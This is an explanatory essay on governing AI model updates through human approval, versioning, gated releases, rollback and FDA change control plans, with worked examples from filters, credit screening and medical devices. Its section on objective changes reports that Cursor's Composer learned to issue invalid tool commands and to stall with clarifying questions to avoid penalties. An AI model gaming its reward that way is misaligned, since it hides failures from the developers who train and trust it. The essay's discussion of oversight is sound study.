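# Human control over AI model updates as a way to keep adaptation bounded

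## How a model update loop works and where people can control it

Most AI systems that companies run do not learn while in use. Engineers train a model on a fixed dataset, test it and deploy it. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then stay the same until someone installs a newer version. The update loop is the repeated cycle of collecting data, retraining, testing, releasing and monitoring. The rules for this loop, called change control, specify what may change, who must approve a change, what tests it must pass and how operators undo it.

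Change control is simplest for a fixed-scope service, such as a spam filter. This is an AI system built for one stated task, with set inputs, outputs and permissions, that does not change itself while in use. The safety claim is only that its operators know its task and permissions, and that it behaves after release as it did in testing because it has not changed. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases a much larger argument on the same fact, that AI systems "can act without learning, learn without acting".

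The claim covers how the service maps inputs to outputs, but not its error rate, which also depends on the inputs it receives. This problem is usually called concept drift, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several causes that look alike from outside. In real drift, the right answer for a given input changes, as when a harmless phrase becomes a code word. Formally, this is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of label Y given input X. In covariate drift, only the mix of inputs changes, for example because a platform opens in a new country. Data corruption is an upstream fault, such as a broken feed, and a model retrained on corrupted data learns the fault.

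Opponents make this worse by looking for changes that nobody will notice. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity filters, gives the example of coded language and abuse aimed at particular groups, which can grow while the overall statistics of the text change only modestly. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, makes the general point in formal terms that a system that met its specification on one date can fail it later even if none of its files have changed.

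One proposal for keeping adaptation bounded is to let the service change only through versions that people approve. It combines five controls. With human approval of each version, a named person reviews the evidence on a newly trained version (the candidate) and decides whether it replaces the version in service (the incumbent). With a fixed training objective, every retraining raises the same score or lowers the same loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answers are), using the same reward signals weighted the same way. Versioning gives each release an identity and a record from which engineers can rebuild it. Staged rollout gives a new version to a small first share of users, called the canary, and then to a growing share. Rollback returns the service to an earlier version.

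### A content filter retrained every month

For example, a platform might use a filter to detect scam posts. The filter gives each post a single score between 0 and 1 based on its text and image. Posts that score above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest are published immediately. The filter has no permission to delete posts, ban users or send messages. Scammers adapt to the filter, so the platform retrains it once a month.

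The example is invented, but a system at Pinterest is similar. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores image-and-text items for low quality and uses that score alone to pass or escalate each one. Pinterest has deployed the scoring model, but the results on monthly retraining come from an offline replay of six months of production data.

The month begins with data collection, which the filter has already shaped. Reviewers label every post that scores above the threshold but only an audit sample of those below it. A scam that scores low and escapes the audit never becomes a training example, so a filter retrained on the available labels can keep missing the same scams. The control is to record how each post came to be labeled and how likely the audit was to pick it, then weight each audited post by the inverse of that probability. Suppose auditors check one in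 a hundred posts below the threshold and find 3 scams, while reviewers find 700 above it. With weighting, the 3 count as about 300, so the filter is missing roughly 300 of every 1,000 scams. Without weighting, it would seem to miss 3 of 703.

Gao and colleagues measured how much the choice of training data affects the share of low-quality items a model misses. They count an item as missed if it lands in the lower-scoring half of the traffic, which they assume passes without review. In the last month of the replay, a model refreshed on a random sample of past data missed 15.56 per cent, while one refreshed on its own observed errors missed 71.92 per cent. They therefore constrain each batch before training, keeping the share of low-quality items near its natural rate and the spread of scores near that of a reference distribution. Averaged over the monthly cycles, a model that was never refreshed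 missed 21.69 per cent, compared with 17.73 per cent for random refreshing and 13.29 per cent for the constrained batches. Not updating therefore led to more misses, though these averages do not separate the effect of drift from the benefit of more training data.

An opponent can also use data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data to make the next version behave as the opponent wants. For instance, hundreds of accounts could report honest posts as scams. Keeping a dated snapshot of the data lets investigators find out afterwards what it contained, but doesn't prevent the poisoning.

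Human control at the labelling step is meant to prevent wrong or inconsistent labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system built on a library of past cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds, a random tenth of each round's labels went through double-blind review, and a batch entered the library only when agreement exceeded 95 per cent. High agreement shows that moderators read the policy the same way, but not that the policy is good. At Pinterest, a second model writes reasons for the human labels as extra training material, but it is not allowed to overwrite the labels. That restriction seems wise, since a spot check flagged 7.8 per cent of the reasons as unfaithful to the evidence.

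Training then produces the candidate. The control at this step is a fixed objective, which is meant to stop anyone from quietly changing what the model is trained to do, for example by adding a term for user engagement to a scam filter. In the Pinterest replay, each month's candidate trains on 50,000 selected examples, starting from the previous month's weights, so it also inherits the previous version's errors. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a reference design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, states that retraining creates "a candidate, not an automatic replacement".

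Testing is meant to find regressions, or ways a new version is worse than the one it replaces. Gao and colleagues set the threshold on the current month's data, freeze it, and score the candidate version on the next month's data, so they don't test it on data it has already learned from. A model can improve on average and still regress in some respect. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), further training raised a drifting safety classifier's recall (the share of unsafe items it catches) by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five training runs the updated classifier violated the earlier standard on blocking harmless content. A release gate, which accepts or rejects candidates, would probably have accepted those four if it checked only recall.

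No gate is certain to be right, because its decisions rest on a finite sample. Alenezi calls a gate sound at level δ if the probability of admitting a candidate that fails the specification is at most δ. With δ at 5 per cent, an unfit candidate has at most a one in twenty chance of being admitted. The guarantee covers only the qualities included in the specification.

A person then decides whether to approve the candidate. Kazemzadeh and Naderi have the reviewer compare it with both the current model and the fallback, and check for regressions in the segments that matter most. The approver is meant to catch failures that nobody wrote a test for. On the scam filter, that might be a candidate that scores well but holds back twice as many posts in one language as the current model does.

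Approved updates are released in stages. Many operators first run a shadow test, in which the candidate model scores live traffic but nobody acts on the scores. Pinterest ran its scoring model this way for three weeks. The update then goes to a small group, perhaps one user in a hundred. This canary release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed, and its size and duration determine which faults it can reveal. It also delays good updates. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy with a two-stage canary on 13 data streams, scoring it by correct predictions minus penalties for actions such as retraining. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the chance to roll back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. That penalty is very low, and the experiments weighted all errors equally, which would suit few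 content filters.

Monitoring is meant to catch unnoticed declines in a model's performance, but the labels needed to measure accuracy arrive late. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore compute accuracy only for the period the labels cover, and check the inputs immediately, which can reveal a broken feed. When drift appears, their policy is to retrain only if enough labels exist and the deployed model has measurably got worse. Otherwise, the system alerts a human and leaves the deployed model in place. Kazemzadeh and Naderi set a stricter rule, under which a drift signal starts an investigation but does not authorise a release.

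If a new version turns out to be bad, operators roll it back. In the scheme of Sadeghian and colleagues, a hold on retraining follows. After a corruption fault, nobody may retrain until the data recover or a long timer runs out, since otherwise the loop would train on the same bad data again. After an ordinary loss of quality, the hold has an emergency override. Rollback cannot undo the scams that the bad version let through, because readers have already seen them.

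Update lag is the time from when a new attack or condition appears to when a version that handles it is fully released. If the platform takes its data snapshot on the first of each month and needs two weeks for the remaining steps, a scam that appears on the second can run for about six weeks.

### What a version record must hold

Rollback works only if engineers can rebuild the previous version, and a file of weights is not enough for that. Alenezi treats a system's behaviour as a function of six things: code, data snapshot, feature definitions (the recipes that turn raw data into model inputs), weights, prompts and the logic that links them, and the computing environment. On this view, a rollback has to restore all six. If engineers restored the old weights but kept a new way of cropping images, they would create a third filter that nobody has tested.

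The record also has to establish who is responsible. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Huawei, calls for a note with each release listing changes in data and objective, the regressions testers looked for, and who approved the change. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical-device regulators, lists missing version control as a risk in itself. A complete record for the scam filter would look something like this.

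| Part of the record | For the scam filter | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of trained numbers | Nobody can restore the old version exactly |
| Data snapshot | The month's posts and labels, and how each label arose | Investigators cannot trace a poisoned or mislabelled batch |
| Training objective | The loss, every reward signal and its weight | A change of goal passes for routine retraining |
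| Settings | Learning rate, random seed, review threshold | The same data yield a different filter |
| Surrounding software | Text and image processing, prompts, rules, any outside model | Old weights return to a system they no longer fit |
| Test results | Scores for candidate and incumbent, and the version of the test set | Reviewers cannot compare one month with another |
| Approver | Name, date, reasons, conditions of release | Nobody answers for the decision |

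The table includes the outside model because a service can change even when its operator has changed nothing. The IMDRF draft, for example, lists loss of performance from changes in third-party, general-purpose models.

### Four parts that can change

Retraining is only one way to update a service, and a reviewer can read some changes much more easily than others.

Changes to rules and lists are the easiest updates to review. If someone adds a web address to a block list, the reviewer reads one line and knows more or less what it will do. In *Case as Judge*, moderators similarly update the system by adding audited cases to its library, without retraining. Each case then counts as a vote on any new post that resembles it closely enough. The reviewer can read the whole case but still has to guess which posts it will affect.

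The harness is the instructions, tools and program logic around a model. Alenezi observes that engineers often update systems built on large language models by revising a prompt. The new wording is easy to read, but engineers need to test how it affects the model's answers. Harness changes can also alter permissions. If the scam filter is given a tool that suspends accounts, it exceeds its fixed scope even though its weights haven't changed.

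The person approving an update reads a test report because nobody can read a change in the weights. Pinterest's scoring model, for example, builds on a network of two billion parameters, and the difference between two versions of such a network is a very long list of small numbers.

A change to the objective may be one line of code, but its consequences can be the hardest of all to foresee. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two cases at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its model, Composer, on rewards computed from users' reactions. The team had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then pushed the model towards issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never counted against it, so the team began to count them as failures. Later the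 model started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written, and the team modified the reward function. Both fixes look sensible, but if the objective includes every reward signal, both changed it in the course of ordinary updating, and a strict rule of fixed objectives would have required separate approval for each.

Cursor's loop is also very fast. Jackson and colleagues report that it releases a new version as often as every five hours, following automatic tests. Each version is still saved and tested, and engineers can restore the previous one. A model that learns continuously in use doesn't pause between updates for testing. Its weights change with each example or small batch, so the model that someone tested in the morning is different by the afternoon. Sadeghian and colleagues object that adaptive learners of this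 kind cannot detect and reverse a step that made the model worse. An engineer could regularly save and test a copy and serve only the copies that pass, but this would be an update loop with a short cycle.

### Where opinions divide

There are four main positions on how to govern such a loop. Supporters of version-by-version approval hold that a service stays bounded if people examine and accept each candidate before it is used. Others want an authority to approve a change plan once. The plan describes the permitted updates and their tests, and updates within it need no new authorisation. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this idea to AI in medical devices in the United States. Advocates of automatic gates would let tests decide ordinary cases and bind human approval, in Alenezi's words, "to consequence rather than to routine".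 Sceptics doubt that reviewing versions bounds the loop at all, because the data, the opponents and the model's own past outputs continue to influence what it learns.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether a human approver who relies on the test report catches anything the tests miss, and about how well good results on last month's posts predict performance against next month's scammers. They also disagree about whether a canary release can expose a serious fault before it spreads, and how long a service under attack can safely wait for a person to approve an update.

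People also have to choose which version to compare a candidate with. A filter that wrongly blocks one per cent more harmless posts each month could pass every comparison with its predecessor, yet after a year it would wrongly block nearly 13 per cent more. Comparing every candidate with the first version would catch that increase, but it could also lead people to reject changes the service needs to adapt to new conditions.

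## The case that approved updates keep an AI service bounded

People who want a human to approve each version point out that a deployed model, unlike an employee, does not learn on the job. A new accountant learns whether or not her employer wants her to, and after a year she works differently. Drexler argues that debates about controlling AI often miss this difference because they treat competence and learning as one thing, and so assume that any capable system must keep changing. Even a human expert whom a drug had left unable to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that expert intelligent. In AI, competence and learning are routinely separate, and each release can be "a fixed, stable software object".

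When he wrote this in 2019, many discussions of advanced AI pictured a single agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. He proposed that many services, each built for a task, could provide the same abilities, and that building new services could be one of those tasks. Running copies of a service send back their experience, a central development process trains an upgrade on it, and developers test the upgrade before installing it. The service still improves, but someone can inspect each improvement before it affects anyone.

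Drexler thinks developers have good reason to work this way even if they care nothing for control. If N copies of a system pool their experience, they gather the same amount in 1/N of the time, and the training cost per copy falls to 1/N. His example is self-driving cars. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and a car that learned only from its own trips could not have competed with one that learned from the whole fleet. Pooling also saves human attention, because a person can explain an unfamiliar situation once for all the copies. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that a particular copy runs into that error is at most 1/N.

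On this view, an upgrade is an ordinary development task, like design or testing, and developers can bound it by its purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. Optimisation should also help to keep a system on its task, since effort spent on anything else makes it less efficient. This may well stop a scam filter from doing things other than filtering, but it does not help when the filter keeps to its task and does it badly for one group of users.

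### Which human roles slow the loop

Competing developers have a reason to take people out of the research and development loop, because people are slow. Drexler replies that people can be involved in three ways, only one of which causes delay. Participation means acting inside the loop, so the work may have to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching such things as information flows, resource use and the capabilities of finished components, and stepping in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can go on outside the loop while it runs at full speed, so developers who remove participation to save time can keep the other two.

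In the scam filter, choosing the training objective is guidance, and watching error rates after release is monitoring. Approving each candidate version is participation, because the release waits for that approval. So his argument that oversight need not reduce speed supports guidance and monitoring, but not version approval, which the proposal relies on most.

Supporters can recover part of their case with another of his distinctions, between tactical and strategic decisions. Missile guidance and financial trading are tactical, and speed matters so much in them that people who insist on deciding for themselves will lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and often unclear criteria. An AI system that can make them well can also offer people excellent options, so people lose little by keeping the choice. A strategy developed slowly can also include fast actions. The United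 States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike.

A content filter already scores each post immediately, with no person involved, while people decide once a month which version to use and can take a day to do so. The approved version could also come with standing permissions, such as letting staff on duty lower the review threshold during an attack.

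Human approval of updates becomes difficult when neither the current version nor its standing permissions can handle an attack, because the choice of version is then itself urgent. Drexler expects surprises that demand such swift strategic rethinking to be rare, particularly if leaders have had excellent advice. That may be true in national strategy, but scammers regularly devise new attacks.

### What the argument lacks for a service under attack

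Drexler's claim that human oversight need not slow progress covers only basic technology research, a limit that people who cite him can easily overlook. By this he means work on algorithms, architectures, training methods and research tools. Unlike applications, such research has no direct effect on the outside world. He places the development of applications "beyond the scope of the present discussion", adding only that many will need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. A retrained scam filter is an application in this sense. Elsewhere he warns that even effective oversight isn't enough, since a system can give people what they think they want and still do harm.

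To extend the argument to such a filter, its supporters have to account for opponents, among other things. The 1/N figure makes sense if errors turn up by chance, one copy at a time. But all the copies run the same version, so a scammer who finds a gap in one can use it against all of them the same afternoon. The argument then depends on the word "promptly", and so on the update lag, which includes the time spent waiting for approval. Pooled experience is also less trustworthy here than in the example of the cars, because other drivers rarely try to mislead the fleet, while scammers may poison the training data. Somebody therefore has to check the data before training as well as the candidate afterwards.

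Supporters also need a bound on the whole series of versions, since small monthly changes add up. That requires something to stay the same across every update, and permissions are the easiest thing to hold constant. If the filter can only output a score, and no update may change that, then the worst it can do after any number of updates is score posts badly. I think this bound is the strongest part of the supporters' case.

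In the update loop, the only limit on how badly an updated model may score comes from the tests that each candidate must pass.

Drexler's later writing keeps the main position and leaves this gap open. In his proposal for "open agencies", some AI models propose plans, others criticise them and people choose. He concedes that a single agent may work perfectly well for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving. Scoring posts is a task of that kind, though updating the filter looks more like the slow, many-sided work he has in mind. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) adds another reason to keep models fixed, which is that a model with no memory of earlier problems has less opportunity to collude with other models in deceiving people. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he again describes AI as something that developers train and then deploy, a pattern they can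 keep "wherever it is useful". He also lists distributional shift, a change in the inputs a model meets, among the risks that remain, and a filter under attack faces this routinely.

His 2019 report treated AI-driven improvement of AI research as a prospect, but his later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes its early stages as already under way, through many separate tools and with people still involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none can yet design and build its successor alone. Faster research makes the question of who approves an application's updates more pressing, but these essays don't address it. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, for instance, is about what researchers should build first.

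The factual premise has held up better than one might expect. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, experimental models that learn continually are nowhere near the scale of a consumer product. A common workaround is to add small trainable layers to a frozen base model. Developers can undo an update by removing these layers, although reviewers still cannot read what the layers have learned.

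### Changing only the harness

A stricter version of the position restricts updates to things that a reviewer can read. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes that operators freeze a model's weights and change only the harness. His setting is a credit pipeline where several language-model agents check clients and draft decisions, and supervisors expect each change to be named, tested and approved. The harness consists of named units, each with its own instructions, tool-use rules and output format. An update edits or replaces one unit, so a reviewer can see the difference as text, and operators can undo it by restoring the old text.

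Operators pin the weights by recording a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, so they would notice if the file were replaced. The system logs every decision on a candidate before anything is deployed, and each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can delete or reorder entries without breaking the chain. However, the service can learn only what instructions and combinations of units can express. A scam filter built this way could respond to a new trick if its model could recognise the trick from a description. Otherwise, engineers would have to replace the model.

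Akhtyamov tested the idea in simulation. Each run contains 23,000 alerts about clients. An alert has a type, such as adverse press coverage or a political connection, and a chain of company ownership. Under the original rule, the system should flag a case if the alert's type counts and the ownership stake at the first link of the chain is at least 25 per cent. After 70 per cent of the alerts, a supervisor reinterprets the rule by either raising the threshold, excluding some types of alert, or applying the threshold to the effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along the chain. Someone with 60 per cent of a company that owns 30 per cent of another has an effective stake of 18 per cent in the second, so the system would flag the case under the original rule but not under the new one.

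All three changes make the old harness raise too many false alarms. A local loop then tries small edits, such as a higher threshold. If it fails three times in a row on the same kind of error, a global loop tries replacing the whole check with another from a library. Candidates from both loops go through the same release gate.

#### The admission rule

The gate tests each candidate update on past cases with known correct answers. It admits the update only if the update clearly reduces the kind of error that prompted it and doesn't make many currently correct answers wrong.

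For the reduction, take the n past cases on which that kind of error is possible. Let b be the number that the incumbent gets wrong and the candidate gets right, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The estimated improvement is

g = (b − c) / n

and its estimated variance is

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³.

The candidate meets one condition if g − 1.96√v, the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, is greater than zero. A small gain that could easily be luck therefore does not count. The gate also rejects the candidate if it gets wrong more than 0.5 per cent of all the past cases that the incumbent answers correctly.

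One rejected candidate shows why the gate needs both tests. After a change to effective stakes, the local loop proposed to stop flagging one type of alert, formal designations. Among 4,561 past cases that the system should clear, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. The candidate therefore passed the improvement test easily, with g at 283/4,561, or 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9). But the gate rejected it because it also spoiled 864 of the 6,696 answers that had been correct, or 12.9 per cent, mostly by clearing people whom the system should have flagged. After 21 such failures the global loop took over. Its fifth attempt, a check on the effective stake, cut false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and spoiled only 0.31 per cent of correct answers.

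#### How the ungated loop loosened the screen

Akhtyamov tested three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity, ten times each, for 90 runs. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidates, and none of them increased errors on the half of past cases that the gate never used. For comparison, he replaced the gate with a weaker check that admits a candidate if it reduces the errors visible in the latest 500 alerts. That version admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged.

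One rule change made some types of alert stop counting, and its results at the middle severity show the pattern clearly. The last column is the number of extra errors during the adaptation period, compared with a system that had the correct harness from the start.

| Way of updating | False alarms, % | Missed flags, % | Extra errors while adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 36.9 | 1.8 | 780 |
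| Correct harness installed after 2,000 alerts | 2.0 | 1.8 | 455 |
| Both loops with the gate | 2.0 | 1.8 | 236 |
| Both loops with the weaker check | 2.0 | 79.7 | 940 |
| Both loops with the gate, old labels | 36.9 | 1.8 | 780 |

Under the weaker check, the system largely stopped flagging cases, so false alarms fell and the check would seem to have worked perfectly to anyone who looked only at those. Analysts review every flagged case, so they see every false alarm. They audit only 5 per cent of cleared cases, so they see about one miss in twenty. Suppose an edit removes 100 false alarms and creates 100 misses. The total number of errors stays the same, but the number analysts see falls by about 95, and the weaker check accepts the edit. The same check did little damage when the rule change was a higher threshold, because flagging fewer cases happened to be the right repair.

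The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the admission formula, however, because the gate had correct labels for all its past cases, while the weaker check used a lopsided sample of recent ones. A simple check that gave each audited miss its proper weight of twenty might have avoided much of the harm. The experiment does show that an update loop can wreck a service while every number its operators normally see improves.

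#### Why a person had to rewrite the rule

The last row of the table matters most for human control. The gate tests candidates against past cases, but after a reinterpretation the old labels still reflect the old rule, so a correct repair looks like a series of new mistakes. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct harness 470 times.

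Akhtyamov proposes that compliance staff write the new interpretation as a short executable rule, which then relabels the stored cases automatically. He therefore claims autonomy only for the search for a harness, not for the rule that guides it. If the staff encode the rule wrongly, the loop will adapt to the mistake, although a short rule with a named author is easy to check.

This is guidance in the 2019 report's terms, because people decide what counts as correct and the loop searches for a harness that achieves it. This setup also makes the simulated task rather artificial, since a rule that can label every past case correctly could have been used to decide the new ones. The search would be useful in a real pipeline, where agents have to extract the facts from documents before any rule can be applied.

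#### How far the result carries

The simulation used only synthetic data and no language model. A fixed rule with 2 per cent random errors stood in for the agents, and a random search over a short list of edits stood in for the model that would propose changes. The library already contained the right replacement check. The simulation therefore tests whether the gate selects good changes from a list that includes them, and Akhtyamov says explicitly that it doesn't test whether a language model could invent them. A model writing free text could propose changes that do harm in far more ways than a wrong threshold can.

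The figure of zero harmful admissions is also weaker evidence than it seems. The gate tested changes on the even-numbered past cases and the audit used the odd-numbered ones, with labels from the same rule, so a change that passed on one half would nearly always pass on the other. The final 15 per cent of alerts provide better evidence, because they arrived after the rule change and were not used in the adaptation. On those alerts, the gated loops matched the correct harness on both kinds of error in every setting except the most severe change to effective stakes.

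In that setting the gate was too strict. The simulated random errors make some wrong answers right by luck, and a correct repair turns those answers into errors. A large repair affects many cases, so it can exceed the 0.5 per cent limit through noise alone. The gate rejected the correct harness 24 times, five of the ten runs never recovered, and false alarms averaged 18.1 per cent. A cautious gate may therefore hold back a service that needs a large change quickly. Raising the limit to 1 per cent let all ten runs recover. No harmful change got through at either limit, so the runs cannot show how much protection is lost by raising it.

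The experiment also did not include human approval. Each log entry records who deployed the change, which in the simulation was the gate's own service account. The results still offer some support for human approval, because the loops proposed about 83 candidates per run but the gate admitted fewer than two on average and never more than four. A person could carefully read that many short text changes, but could not review a new set of weights in the same way. The simulation did not test whether a human reviewer would catch anything the gate had missed.

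The speed advantage is similarly uncertain. In the table, the gated loops made about half as many extra errors as an engineer who installs the correct harness after 2,000 alerts, but the 2,000-alert delay is an assumption. Under the most severe change to effective stakes, the engineer made 408 extra errors and the loops made 500.

Pinning the weights also has a practical limit, because an outside company that hosts the model can change it while the harness stays the same. Akhtyamov acknowledges that his design doesn't prevent this. Operators would have to send the model a fixed set of test prompts regularly and check whether its answers change.

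For a service with active opponents, though, the simulation's main limit is that the supervisor changed the correct answers while the cases stayed much the same. Applying a new rule to the old cases was enough to update their labels. Scammers change the cases themselves, and a new scam has no past examples to relabel. Until reviewers have found and labelled enough examples, the gate has no data to show that a good candidate update handles the scam well.

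## The case for authorising the update procedure in advance

Approving every version is slowest when the approver is a public authority. A company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States, and it generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works well for a product that stays the same for years, such as a hip implant. But a company that retrained a diagnostic model every month might have to send the agency twelve very similar applications a year, or hold back improvements while doctors kept using an older model.

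With a change plan, the company would apply once and could then release each retrained version without asking again.

### Models frozen in service

Aviation regulators started with the strictest alternative, which is to allow no learning in service. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its guidance on machine learning to models that finish training before approval. That year the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished between learned AI, which stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which continues to change.

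If the model is frozen, the evidence from certification still applies to the software years later. A manufacturer can replace the model, but the replacement is a design change and has to be reviewed, which takes time. That delay is tolerable where conditions change slowly. A camera system that recognises runways will meet new airports and unusual weather, but runways are not designed to evade recognition. A scam filter cannot wait as long for its replacement, because scammers try to make their posts look harmless.

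### The FDA's change plan

The FDA proposed a middle course in a 2019 discussion paper. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* presents it as a response to the need for follow-on applications. A manufacturer would list the changes it expected to make and the method for making them, and the agency would review both with the original device. Congress gave these "predetermined change control plans" (PCCPs) a legal basis in 2022 for all medical devices. PCCPs are optional, as officials explained in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

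The FDA issued the current guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, after a first final version in December 2024. Both versions include the three-part plan and the example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk's (2025) summary of the August text, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the December 2024 version, the FDA asks for a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also has to state how often it will update the device, whether software will install the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same update. A plan can cover continuous learning, although the agency suggests limiting what automatic updates may change.

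In the second part, the modification protocol, the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The test data must not be used in training and should generally come from different hospitals. Brown and Szewczyk add that the protocol should include rollback criteria and checks that a change aimed at one measure does not worsen others.

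The third part is the impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined. The combination matters because a retrained model and a new type of scanner might each pass their tests but work badly together.

Planned changes may include retraining on the same type of input to improve performance, accepting that input from new sources, and improving performance for a group of patients on whom data used to be scarce. Every change must keep the device within its intended use and, with few exceptions, within its indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients it is meant for. The FDA's hypothetical examples illustrate these limits.

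| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
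| Software that assists with ultrasound scans of the shoulder | Retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children that the plan did not mention |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes the change listed in its plan but tests the result differently, so the plan no longer covers the update. A company that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court injunction. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application.

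The manufacturer should state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what it changed, the data it used and how well the device now performs. The public summary of the device should list the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Most of these are recommendations because the guidance is not binding, but the law allows the FDA to require labelling for safe use.

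Under a change plan, the agency no longer reviews each version, but people may still approve each one. The quality rules that the FDA cites require manufacturers to review and approve changes to a device's design and to record the approvals. A company's staff can therefore approve every candidate while the regulator approves only the plan, so the first two positions on governing the update loop can be combined.

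### A patient monitor, from retraining to release

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Its AI model sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of dangerous instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

Its plan sets two conditions. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and any drop in sensitivity, the share of real episodes that set off the alarm, must be smaller than a fixed margin relative to the original device. The FDA does not specify the numbers, so suppose that the original device detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on 2,000 recorded episodes that neither has trained on. The original detects 1,800 and the candidate detects 1,790,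 catching 60 that the original missed but missing 70 that the original caught.

The difference in sensitivity is (60 − 70) / 2,000, or −0.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with the same variance formula as Akhtyamov's gate, runs from −1.6 to +0.6. The lower end is above −2, so the candidate passes. With only 500 episodes in the same proportions, the interval would extend to −2.7 and the candidate would fail, even though its measured sensitivity would be the same. The manufacturer therefore has to plan the size of the test as well as the margin.

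If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without submitting an application to the FDA.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to claim this as a new use, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application.

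In both endings, the plan sets the margin against the original device rather than the latest update, so that small permitted losses don't add up over many releases. The law has a similar rule for companies that seek clearance because a new device resembles an older one. They must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the older device's plan.

### An update made under a real plan

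Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change plan. IMVARIA developed a second version under that plan, described in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that includes IMVARIA staff. The new version adds another neural network of a different design and takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as new inputs. If these are missing, the software uses the original model.

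The plan set a margin of 10 percentage points for any loss in sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original validation study, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version found 34 of the 83 and the second found 37. Among the other 217 patients, false positives fell from 29 to 26. The confidence intervals included losses of at most 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 in specificity, so the update passed easily. The gains were small enough to be due to chance.

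The 10-point margin was wide, since it is about a quarter of the 41 per cent of cases the device finds. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision, and that improvements could previously take years to reach patients. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that reusing the same patients is not independent validation. A company that tested many versions on these 300 people could also end up selecting models that happened to perform well on them.

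### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have adopted the idea so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. They found a list of modifications for 90 per cent of the plans, a protocol for 83 per cent, a way of notifying users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. Eglovitch (2026) reports these results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

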